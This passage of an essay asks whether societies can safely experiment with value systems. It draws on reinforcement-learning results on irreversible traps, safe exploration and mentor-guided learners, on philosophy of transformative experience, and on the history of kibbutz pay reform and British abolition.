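The proof begins with an agent that tries some course of action a certain number of times and then stops. The agent has no evidence against a world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal payoffs forever. If it were in that world, stopping would make it fall short permanently. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world must therefore try everything infinitely often.

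If an agent keeps trying something that has a probability of at least ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, about 37% of agents survive a hundred attempts and fewer than 1% survive five hundred. The only other outcome is that the agent becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too.

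One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An agent that weighs probabilities can reach the same decision. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should try. If an attempt in period 100 fails, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should give up, although it may miss a large reward.

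This limits how far a society can take the advice to test values early and often. People who defend a failed system by saying the next attempt might be different use the proof's argument, and no finite number of failures can refute them. A society that accepted this argument for every value system would eventually adopt one it could not leave.

### Keeping a way back

People who learn dangerous skills usually make sure that they can stop. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice who flies a radio-controlled helicopter so low that switching it off would land it safely, and skiers who avoid a slope into a valley that has no lift. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever the experiment ends, the learner can get home with a probability of at least δ. The learner then follows the δ-safe policy with the best expected mix of reward and new information.

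Two of their examples apply to societies as well as to robots. In one, the learner is certain that a route home exists but has two equally likely maps, each showing a different route. Setting out is unsafe because the learner would not know which way to turn. Similarly, a kibbutz might be sure that some reform would restore trust after a failed trial, without knowing which reform. In the other, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state and differ only in how often. A list of forbidden steps is therefore not enough, and the learner has to judge whole plans. For example, one year of private salaries may be reversible when ten years would not be.

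Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Their algorithm instead applies a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, so it may reject some good plans that are safe. In simulations, including one of Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods, which tended to get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its learner, a rover on an unknown map, starts from points known to be safe and works outwards.

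Any guarantee short of certainty weakens with repetition. If each of twenty independent trials has a 95% chance of being reversible, the chance that all twenty are reversible is only 36%. A society that experiments often therefore needs a higher standard for each trial than one that experiments once.

These methods also need some initial knowledge. In *ACTSAFE*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to ensure safety without any, and they start their learner with a set of policies that meet the safety limit. The learner tries the policies in this set whose effects it predicts least well. As its predictions improve, it adds policies similar enough to a safe one that they should stay within the limit even under the worst plausible forecast.

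*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that needs only one cautious policy as a fallback. Before each action, the learner adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if it takes the action and then returns to the fallback. If the total would reach a fixed limit, the fallback takes over immediately. The learner practises in a simulation that ends whenever this happens, which pushes it to find policies that do better than the fallback while staying within the limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that the learner stays within the limit with high probability throughout training, and they tested it both in simulation and on physical hardware.

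An established custom could serve a society as this kind of fallback. But Wendl and colleagues assume that the learner starts afresh after each episode, and a kibbutz that closes its dining hall has no such reset. Their method also takes the measure of harm as given, whereas the members of a kibbutz trying private salaries disagree partly about whether unequal incomes are a harm.

### Asking a mentor

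A learner that knows less can rely on a mentor's knowledge. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 7% of steps and got more reward than the mentor did. It also outperformed three agents that explored on their own until they fell into the traps. This suggests that a guide who knows only what to avoid can be very useful.

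Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) reduce this danger by making the agent plan for the worst. The agent keeps enough of its most probable world models to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If the mentor's policy looks clearly better than that worst result, the agent may ask the mentor to act instead.

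Both agents eventually do at least as well as their mentors while asking for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event. The designers can make this as probable as they like without listing the events that worry them. However, the calculations are far too large to carry out exactly, and the guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first abolition of slavery would have been as unprecedented as the first nuclear war, so the agent would have left both to its mentor.

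Both papers point out that a mentor may avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. Some disasters take such a complicated series of steps that a sensible person would never cause them by accident, but that person might not notice the danger in somebody else's plan. A learner is therefore safer asking "What would you do?" than "May I do this?" A court or a supervisor that can only approve or block proposals gives weaker protection than one that shows how to act.

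Kosoy assumes a mentor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least a small probability ε. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by how likely it considers each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If so, the learner lets the mentor act instead. Otherwise the action must be safe, since a mentor who never enters traps might take it. The learner drops hypotheses that new evidence makes very unlikely.

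With this method, the learner's regret grows roughly as *h*^(3/4) and its requests for help as *h*^(1/4), where *h* is how far ahead it plans. If *h* becomes 16 times longer, total regret becomes 8 times larger and the number of requests only doubles, so the average regret per period halves.

### Learning from similar situations

Kosoy's learner has only a finite number of possible states, so it can return to a state it has seen before. A society never faces exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, and their learner relies on similarity instead. In each period it does the following:

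1. It observes the situation and gets a proposed action from a weighted set of candidate policies.
2. It searches its record for situations in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures how close the nearest one is to the present.
3. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and adds the case to its record.
4. If the nearest is close enough, it takes the proposed action.
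5. In a small, randomly chosen share of periods it asks the mentor anyway, and reduces the weight of every candidate policy that disagreed.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt only with avoiding irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid such harm in every case their model covers will also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. Both the regret and the number of questions are "sublinear", so the average loss and the rate of asking shrink towards zero.

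They may shrink very slowly. Both totals grow roughly as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of periods and *n* is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each total over a million periods comes to 3% of the periods when *n* is 1, 53% when it is 10 and 93% when it is 100. A description of a society would surely need more than a hundred quantities, so for practical purposes the learner would never stop asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that a stock of earlier examples would help a great deal. A society has such a stock in its historical records.

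The theorem depends on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if a learner applies in one situation what the mentor taught it in another, the resulting loss is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. Without this assumption, even a learner with a mentor cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe.

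Gaus gives a reason to doubt that the assumption holds for whole societies. On his rugged landscape, changing a single institution can make a society much more or less just, so *L* would have to be large, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to *L*. Plaut and colleagues could reply that two situations with very different risks are not really similar, and that a better description would place them further apart. But to describe value systems that well, people would have to know which differences between them matter morally, which is much of what a trial is meant to discover.

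### Abstaining without a mentor

Often the learner has no guide to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives it the option of doing nothing instead. In each period, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. When the learner abstains, it does not find out what would have happened had it committed.

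Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in this model but not always sufficient. A learner that always commits in the first period to see what happens can have infinite expected regret if situations are sometimes extreme enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no learner can keep its regret sublinear, because it cannot safely find out whether committing would be beneficial.

Their algorithm always abstains outside a region of familiar situations. Inside the region, it divides situations into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing does harm there. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of periods, so it is only twice as large for a million periods (about 14) as for a thousand (about 7). The algorithm's regret is sublinear as long as situations come independently from one fixed distribution.

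The algorithm does not solve Heaven or Hell. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, since a long enough future can make up for any single loss. A trap, however, keeps doing damage for as long as the future lasts.

For a society, abstaining usually means keeping the present arrangement, and nobody can assume that this yields a reward of 0. If there is a probability *u* that the arrangement does a wrong of size *w* in every period, abstaining for *T* periods has an expected loss of *uwT*, which grows in proportion to time. The algorithm is meant to prevent such growth. Abstention is easier to defend when the present arrangement is merely imperfect than when it may be gravely unjust.

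Sometimes individual members can abstain while their community goes ahead. The veterans of the mixed kibbutzim, for example, kept collective terms that new members cannot join. Such a right protects people from taking part in an experiment against their will, but only while enough of them remain to keep the old arrangement going, such as a common dining hall.

### Who could guide a society

A mentor on values would have to avoid traps and be able to advise in the situation at hand. Kosoy's result also requires the mentor to choose the best action at least occasionally.

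A long tradition has not destroyed the people who follow it, which is some evidence that it avoids traps. But a tradition can also last for centuries among people who are already in a trap. Tradition offers little guidance on anything new, such as gene editing, where a learner most needs to ask. It may also exclude the best option. For example, people who follow a custom of keeping women out of government will never learn what happens when women are let in.

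Other societies can advise on what they have already tried, as kibbutzim that had changed their pay rules earlier could advise Degania, but the first society to try something has no one with that experience to consult.

An elected body can consider any question, but it may know no more about right and wrong than the voters who chose it. It would make a better mentor if its members had more time and information than other people, as members of a citizens' assembly might. Its advice also changes from one election to the next, whereas Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy. A learner that relies on answers from successive parliaments could combine pieces of incompatible policies.

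Human overseers of an AI system resemble the guide these researchers have in mind. Plaut and colleagues imagine a doctor who watches over AI surgeons and takes over when an operation becomes difficult. That doctor knows what a good operation looks like, but overseers who have to guide an AI on contested values have authority over it without comparable expertise, and they may disagree with each other. Liaw and Plaut add that giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. People might instead ask an AI for moral advice, but then they would need some other reason to believe that it avoids traps.

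Cohen and colleagues end with a more promising model, parenting. Parents leave some choices to the child but try to arrange the child's surroundings so that nearly every mistake is recoverable, like a broken arm rather than a broken neck, until the child can judge which dangers to avoid. A public body could do something similar for experiments in living by guaranteeing people the right to leave, keeping old institutions in working order and refusing permission for permanent steps.

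This role takes less moral knowledge than choosing the right values, because the guide mainly has to judge what people could undo. The guide still needs some to decide which permanent states are bad enough to count as traps and which, like a lasting ban on slavery, are not.

### When the mentor's values are in doubt

Suppose a mentor always keeps the old arrangement, worth 0.6 a period, and the new one would be worth 0.9. A learner that copies the mentor perfectly has no regret by the standard that Plaut and colleagues use, even if that means keeping slaves because the mentor does. Compared with the best policy, it loses 0.3 each period, or 30 over a hundred periods.

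Their guarantee nevertheless has an unusual advantage under moral uncertainty. The learner never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behaviour does not depend on which payoff function is correct. A single run therefore satisfies the bound for every possible payoff function, provided that the description of each situation includes everything that matters morally. A community could be confident of doing almost as well as its mentor, judged by the correct values, without knowing what those values are. It would not have to convert one moral theory's units into another's, or agree on whether a year of private salaries was worth 0.9 or 0.3.

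Kosoy's result goes further because it measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the mentor's, and it allows the mentor to be mediocre. If there are no traps, even a mentor who acts at random will do, since random choices sometimes include the best action. Applied to a society, this would mean that a guide doesn't need to know which way of life is best, as long as it avoids disasters and gives every other option a chance. However, the bound on the number of questions rises as ε falls.

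But Kosoy's learner knows from the start how much each state is worth. Its hypotheses differ about where actions lead and how the mentor behaves, but they all share one payoff function. The learner can surpass its mentor because it can recognise a better result. Members of a kibbutz who disagree about whether a trial was an improvement have no such payoff function. The theorem would apply to them only if they could agree in advance to measure success by some observable result, such as their considered verdict after a year, and they would then have to trust that verdict.

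Plaut and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds for any values but does not ensure that the learner does better than the mentor. Kosoy's allows the learner to do better, but only as judged by values that are already settled. It is hard to see how a theorem could offer both advantages without further evidence about values. Suppose nothing the learner can observe favours either the individualist theory or the egalitarian one. Then any departure from the mentor on private salaries that is better by one theory is worse by the other. If the switch is permanent, the learner faces the Heaven or Hell problem again, but this time knowing more facts would not help.

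### Dividing decisions among moral theories

An agent that cannot find out which moral theory is correct can still let several theories influence what it does. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built an early agent of this kind. They gave it a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory and tested it on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards somebody else. A utilitarian theory counted every harm, while a deontological theory counted only the harms the agent caused.

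Adding up the theories' scores would require a common unit, so Ecoffet and Lehman looked for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of its units. In "Nash voting", a separate program represents each theory and casts votes for or against each action from a limited budget. With only one decision to make, both programs used their whole budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence always won, even when the other had far more at stake. The results improved when the programs faced two decisions in a row and the importance of the second was uncertain, because they then saved votes for it.

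Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one test the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing ranked highest under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing ranked highest under the deontological theory. Diverting the trolley was a tolerable second choice under both, but apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose it.

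"Variance voting" does find that compromise when the credences are similar. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same average spread, then weights them by credence. However, an option that is never best under either theory can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the basic trolley problem, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never pressed the button, but became much more likely to do nothing.

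For example, suppose five people are on the track. The utilitarian theory gives −1 for diverting the trolley and −5 for doing nothing, while the deontological theory gives −1 and 0. If the rescaling uses this situation alone, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 50%. When the button is added, doomsday accounts for most of the spread in the utilitarian scores, so the difference between −1 and −5 almost disappears after rescaling. The agent then diverts the trolley only if that credence is above about 89%.

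A society that used this rule to choose between value systems would have a similar problem with traps. Putting a catastrophic option on the list would give the theory that objected to it most strongly less influence over unrelated decisions. Removing the option first would solve the problem in this simple case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that solution to more complicated cases.

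Their agent also learns nothing about which theory is correct. Its designers set the credences, from their own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and can change them later without retraining the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman describe building an agent that revises its credences from experience as an ambitious goal for future research. In newer work on safe exploration, the learners of Wendl and colleagues and of Liaw and Plaut explore carefully, but neither is uncertain about what counts as a reward.

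An agent that combined the two approaches would face a kind of trap that neither includes. If it revised its credences by the usual rules of probability, a theory whose credence had fallen to exactly zero could never recover, whatever the agent experienced afterwards, so the agent could not regain its earlier doubts even if it returned to its old way of life.

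## The view that trying a value changes the person who judges it

An agent that has lost its earlier doubts may be wrong about what is valuable, but there is still a fact about what is valuable. Some philosophers question whether trials of values can be judged against any such fixed standard. Living a certain way can change what people care about, so they may judge a trial by values they acquired from it.

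The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the best-known version of this problem in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which opens with a choice about becoming a vampire. In an extract published by Oxford University Press (2014), everyone who has become a vampire loves it, would never go back, and says a mere human cannot understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if people must have it to know what it will be like for them and it also changes their core preferences. The vampires' enthusiasm is therefore hard to use as evidence, because becoming a vampire may have changed what they enjoy.

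### Becoming a parent

Paul's main real example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person estimates how good and how likely each outcome is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. When people decide whether to have a child, the outcome that usually matters most to them is what their own life would be like.
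3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
4. A childless person therefore cannot put even a rough value on that outcome.
5. Having a child may also replace the person's core preferences.
6. So a person who chooses by imagining life as a parent cannot choose rationally, whether they decide to have a child or to remain childless.

The conclusion follows from the person's ignorance alone. The change in preferences makes that ignorance more serious, because the person is also deciding who to become.

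Paul defends the claim about ignorance with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary does not know what red looks like until she leaves, so she cannot know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks prospective parents are in the same position. Babysitting may teach them how to change a nappy, but not how they will feel about their own child. Cautious rules do not help either, because someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome still has to know how bad each outcome would be.

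People could instead ignore their own feelings and go by statistics. Paul cites one analysis of survey data that found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than non-parents, and another study that found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. If the evidence clearly favoured remaining childless, Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, would have to decide against having one simply because other parents were less happy. Paul finds this bizarre. She concludes that people must either set aside what they personally want or stop claiming to choose rationally.

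The bandit model allows for ignorance, since a gambler does not know what a machine pays. But the gambler can usually say how high or low the payoff could be, try the machine several times and go back to another one. If Paul is right, prospective parents can do none of this. Their decision then resembles the Heaven or Hell problem, with the added difficulty that they may later disagree with their present selves about which outcome is Heaven and which is Hell.

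### Big decisions

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described this difficulty three decades earlier in *Opting* (1985). She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works well for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls making a very big personal decision "opting". Such a decision transforms the core of a person's beliefs and desires and is irrevocable, and the person knows both when deciding. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", because the person goes on measuring their life against it. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds changing one's nationality.

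Ordinary learning also changes what people believe and want, but usually in ways that follow from what they believed before and what they have just observed. Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting can change how a person organises experience, much as the background of a picture can suddenly become its subject. The person knows that this may happen but cannot foresee the result. They have to choose by their present standards, even though their later self will judge what to do by different ones.

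Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) includes the story of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. Suppose his two possible lives have these values per period:

| Life | By his earlier standard | By his later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 0.6 | 0.3 |
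| Have a child | 0.3 | 0.9 |

His regret, in the bandit sense, depends on which standard he uses. Having a child loses him 0.3 a period by his earlier standard, while remaining childless would have lost him 0.6 by his later one. Since he acquires the later standard only by having a child, whichever life he chooses will look best to him once he is living it. If he reports after a year that life is worth 0.9, the report may be accurate without showing that the earlier figure of 0.3 was a mistake. A rule for weighing earlier preferences against later ones could produce a single figure, but he would need some reason to accept that rule.

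Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people can sometimes avoid opting by dividing a big step into small reversible ones. A couple might live together before marrying, and an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. This is also the usual argument for a pilot. But she warns that people can "drift" through a series of small decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. Suppose kibbutz members will accept a change only if the share of their own pay they keep is at most ten percentage points above what they are used to. They would reject a jump from full sharing to full private salaries. Yet if they get used to each new level within a year, ten annual votes could take them the whole way, even though each step was reversible.

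### When a community changes its judges

Ullmann-Margalit's examples include the socialist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become the "New Jews" of their ideals. People like them founded kibbutzim, a choice similar to becoming a parent but made as a group. They could not know what a lifetime of shared income would be like, and they expected it to change them. Unlike the man who feared becoming boring, they wanted the change. If members had stayed comfortable and said they were satisfied but never come to care more about the group, that would have been evidence that the experiment had failed.

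Some people do not want to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will destroy his ideals, and tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. He would not treat his older self's contentment as a better-informed judgment. A kibbutz member who opposed private salaries could likewise deny that members who had got used to them, and now approved, were better judges.

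A community's verdict can also change because its membership changes. Suppose that 60 of a kibbutz's 100 members prefer equal sharing and 40 prefer private salaries, but all agree to try salaries. During the trial, 15 supporters of equal sharing leave and 20 people who like the new terms join. Support for salaries rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Counting only the original members' votes would remove the newcomers' effect, but would leave out people who now have to live with the result.

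Communities have one advantage over prospective parents. Some people can keep the old way of life while others try the new one, so there are still judges who hold the old standard. But if Paul is right, those judges do not know what the new life is like, and the people who do know may no longer share the old standard. So perhaps nobody can apply the old standard to the new life with full knowledge of both.

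Ullmann-Margalit deliberately left out decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. The pioneers were choosing for themselves, so they fit her account. Her account fits less well when a majority imposes a new value system on a minority, or when parents choose a communal upbringing for their children, because the decision also transforms people who did not make it.

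### Discovering values and creating them

One way to restore a fixed target is to ask what people would value after ideal reflection, rather than what they value after a trial. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised this idea in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, arguing that different ways of reflecting may lead the same person to different values and that nothing singles out one procedure as the right one. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, summarises Carlsmith's conclusion as "choices all the way down".

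Torges distinguishes learning facts from becoming a different person, and imagines an AI system that simulates how someone would reflect. The system might predict that more meditation would lead the person to see the world as perfect, while more moral philosophy would lead them to replace it with supercomputers running happy minds. Even if both predictions are accurate, the person still has to decide which kind of reflection to trust.

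Trials raise the same problem. Suppose half of a kibbutz debates equality for a year and then lives on private salaries for a year, while the other half does the same in the opposite order. Both halves think carefully and see the same evidence, but one ends up favouring equal sharing and the other private salaries. If neither has made a mistake, regret can be measured against two different "best policies". A longer trial may not bring them to agree, because each half now interprets new evidence by its own standard.

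Settling on a value can also help to make it one's own. A gambler who settles too early on a poor slot machine keeps losing money, even if they grow fond of it. But a community that decides too early that it values hard work above leisure may reward industrious people and teach its children to admire them, until its members do hold that value. It is then unclear whether the community stopped exploring too soon or became what it had chosen to be. Talk of exploration and exploitation obscures this because it suggests that the right answer existed before anyone started looking. People seem to arrive at their values partly by discovering them and partly by creating them.

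Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming experience from choices that are themselves transforming. In the second kind, someone who commits to equality may change at that moment, before living under any new rules. This would fit the finding that kibbutz members' attitudes began to shift two years before pay reform, but so would ordinary persuasion. Chang also thinks that standard theories of rational choice can handle the experiences Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe without difficulty.

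### Estimating a value without knowing the experience

Many of Paul's critics deny that people need to know what an experience is like to estimate its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend this view about parenthood in *Expecting the Unexpected*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of a mystery box: everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can say what it was like. It seems rational to look. Other critics think some people know more about parenthood than Paul allows, for instance because they helped raise a much younger sibling. Paul answers that such people may already have gone through the transformation.

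She also replies that someone who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like. She wants people to make such personal decisions authentically, by assigning the values themselves. This requirement seems less compelling for a community. Voters who support a pension scheme because it has worked elsewhere are not inauthentic, even if none of them can imagine what old age is like.

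If the critics are right, a community can still use probabilities and expected values to decide whether to run a trial. The 1/3 in the first worked example could then come from reports by people who had tried something similar, but the reports would have to come from the right people. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will have an epidural cannot simply put her own chance at a half. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses a case like this to argue that people facing a transformative experience may not know even the probabilities. A community that relies on reports from volunteers faces the same problem, because it may not know which of the volunteers' traits affected the result.

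The mystery box example also leaves out the change in preferences. People who look inside presumably enjoy what they see by standards they already had. If looking also made them love whatever they saw, their reports would be as unanimous as the vampires' reports and would be no more useful.

### A target that does not depend on the judge

Moral realists believe that some things are right or valuable whatever anybody thinks of them. If they are correct, a value system can have a fixed payoff even if everyone who lives under it changes their mind. The man who had a child was either right or wrong about the value of his new life, and a community can in principle measure its regret against the best policy.

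Realism gives the community no way to observe that payoff. Suppose a new arrangement has a 1/3 chance of being good, and members approve of it after a year with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Their approval then raises the chance that it is good to 82%. Now suppose that living under the arrangement makes people more favorable to it, so that they approve of a bad one with probability 0.8. Approval then raises the chance only to 36%, while rejection lowers it to 20%, so a community whose members tend to adapt learns more when they dislike the result. Realism therefore keeps the payoff fixed and regret well defined, but the community still needs a way to tell whether members approve because they have learned something or because they have grown used to the arrangement.

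Torges adds that people who learn a moral truth may still not want to act on it. They might find it alien or even abhorrent, and would have to choose whether to overcome that reaction. This cannot happen in the bandit model, because a player who knows which machine pays best has no further reason to avoid it.

### Learning what one endorses

People who reject realism can also treat a trial as a way of learning. A constructivist, for example, thinks people make values through reflection and choice rather than discover them. Popper and Hänni suggest that an antirealist who has a new moral reaction can revise their ethical views just as a realist would. The antirealist would describe the revision as a step towards working out what they care about by seeing how they respond to particular situations. Popper and Hänni also compare this to fitting a curve through a set of moral intuitions, though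 they offer it only as a sketch.

For example, a kibbutz member who has always defended equal pay might join a work team and find that they resent earning the same as an idle colleague. From this reaction, they learn something about what fairness already meant to them. On this reading, members' considered reactions can serve as the payoff signal, because members are trying to discover what they endorse. They do not have to worry that their reactions are wrong about a separate moral fact.

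But the comparison with a curve works only while the earlier points stay fixed. If a year on private salaries also changes the member's reactions to old cases, the new curve describes somebody with different intuitions and is not a better fit to the old ones. The constructivist reading therefore suits a short trial of a person's existing commitments better than immersion in a new way of life. On this reading, a trial provides feedback, but its payoff stays fixed only as long as the person keeps endorsing roughly the same things.

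### Valuing the discovery itself

Paul's solution is to give weight to the value of discovering what an experience is like, whether or not it turns out to be good, according to *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, someone offered the chance to become a vampire should ask whether they want to find out what it is like, rather than try to predict how much they would enjoy it. Prospective parents can ask the same question about having a child, and they can answer it without knowing what their new life will be like.

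This restores a reason to explore, but a different one from the reason in the bandit model. A gambler values information only because it improves later choices, whereas discovery in Paul's sense is valuable even if no choices remain. In the first worked example, trying the new arrangement permanently was worth 5.0 in all and never trying it was worth 6.0, so a community that also valued the discovery at more than 1.0 should try it. But Paul denies that anyone could have calculated the 5.0 if the change were transformative, so the community would have to weigh the appeal of discovery against a loss it could not estimate.

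The proposal also gives little help in choosing between unfamiliar value systems, since people could learn as much from living under a cruel one as under a kind one. The people who want the revelation may not be the ones who suffer for it. A parent's curiosity about parenthood does not settle whether a child will have a good life, and a majority's curiosity about private salaries is a weak reason to impose them on everyone else. Someone who mainly wants to know what another value system is like could join a community that already lives by it.

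## Whether live trials yield moral evidence that thought and simulation cannot

The case for trials that risk a trap depends on whether living under a value system gives people evidence of its worth that they cannot get more safely by thinking about it or asking a computer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that it does, first from the life of one man and later from the history of slavery.

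### Mill's upbringing as a test of Bentham

John Stuart Mill's father brought him up on the theory of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the good is pleasure and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression, from which poetry helped him recover.

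In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) treats Mill's life as a test that Bentham's theory failed. As Schliesser explains, it failed because it gave Mill no remedy for his crisis. Mill's unhappiness alone would not have refuted the theory, which does not promise that everyone who believes it will be happy. Mill came to think that some pleasures are higher than others because they involve recognising something excellent, such as beauty or dignity, and that people must cultivate imagination and feeling to enjoy them. This view could explain both why he broke down and why poetry helped. For Anderson, the "crucial test" of a conception of the good is whether it gives someone a way of understanding themselves that they find compelling and that explains and resolves their predicament.

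A follower of Bentham could reply that poetry simply gave Mill more pleasure, which is what Bentham would count. Anderson also argues that theories like Bentham's are self-effacing, meaning roughly that people cannot flourish while guiding their lives by them. But a theory might be depressing to believe and still be true. Mill's upbringing was also unusually strict, so his breakdown may have resulted from his father's teaching methods rather than the ideas his father taught.

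Schliesser points out that others besides Mill were drilled in such principles. Robert Owen taught a similar doctrine to the villagers of New Lanark, and his results partly support Bentham. Owen wanted an orderly, productive population that committed fewer crimes. Mill would have easily met that standard until his breakdown, and perhaps during it. The results of the two trials differed partly because only Mill's included an account of how life seemed to the person living it.

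The question that set off Mill's crisis was a thought experiment, since he only imagined that his reforms had succeeded. His answer was informative because he had lived by Bentham's theory for years, whereas someone who had never done so could have imagined the same thing and learned little from it. Thought and experience are therefore hard to separate in this case, as they are in Anderson's historical case.

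### What changed minds about slavery

Almost everyone now thinks the abolition of slavery was moral progress, but people tend to approve of whatever norms they grew up with. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how a society can tell that a change was progress without assuming the answer. She proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they had reduced their biases or tried new ways of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

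Moral argument alone seems to have worked poorly. Anderson (2015) finds that American abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, were largely ineffective against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. A slaveholder could accept the rule and still be wrong about what an enslaved person wanted.

British campaigners used testimony, a boycott and petitions as well as argument. Anti-Slavery International's *Anti-Slavery Movement* describes how Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved, published an attack on slavery in 1787 that gave British readers a first-hand account. Olaudah Equiano, who was captured at 11 and later bought his freedom, also became well known. Abolitionists asked people to stop eating sugar from the West Indies, and sent Parliament more than 300 petitions from England and 187 from Scotland.

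All this happened decades before Parliament freed anyone in the Caribbean, so the campaigners cannot have learned that slavery was wrong by watching emancipation succeed. This counts against the idea that people can judge a new arrangement only after living under it. It is weaker evidence that thought alone is enough, because Cugoano and Equiano were reporting their own experience. Their readers learned from an existing way of life that its victims had rarely been able to describe in print.

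The historian Christopher Brown explains the timing differently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says the British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s because of circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. If politics made Britons ready to take up the cause, their change of mind is not in itself evidence that they had learned something. But they may still have learned something, since people can become willing to listen for political reasons and then hear good evidence.

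### What emancipation showed

The historian Dexter Gabriel notes that the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he introduced the resolution for it in 1833. On 1 August 1834 the law freed 800,000 people in parts of the British Empire, mostly in the Caribbean. Antigua's planters released everyone outright, while most other colonies made freed people go on working for their former owners for a time as "apprentices". Observers could therefore compare immediate freedom with apprenticeship, although the planters had chosen which island would have full freedom first.

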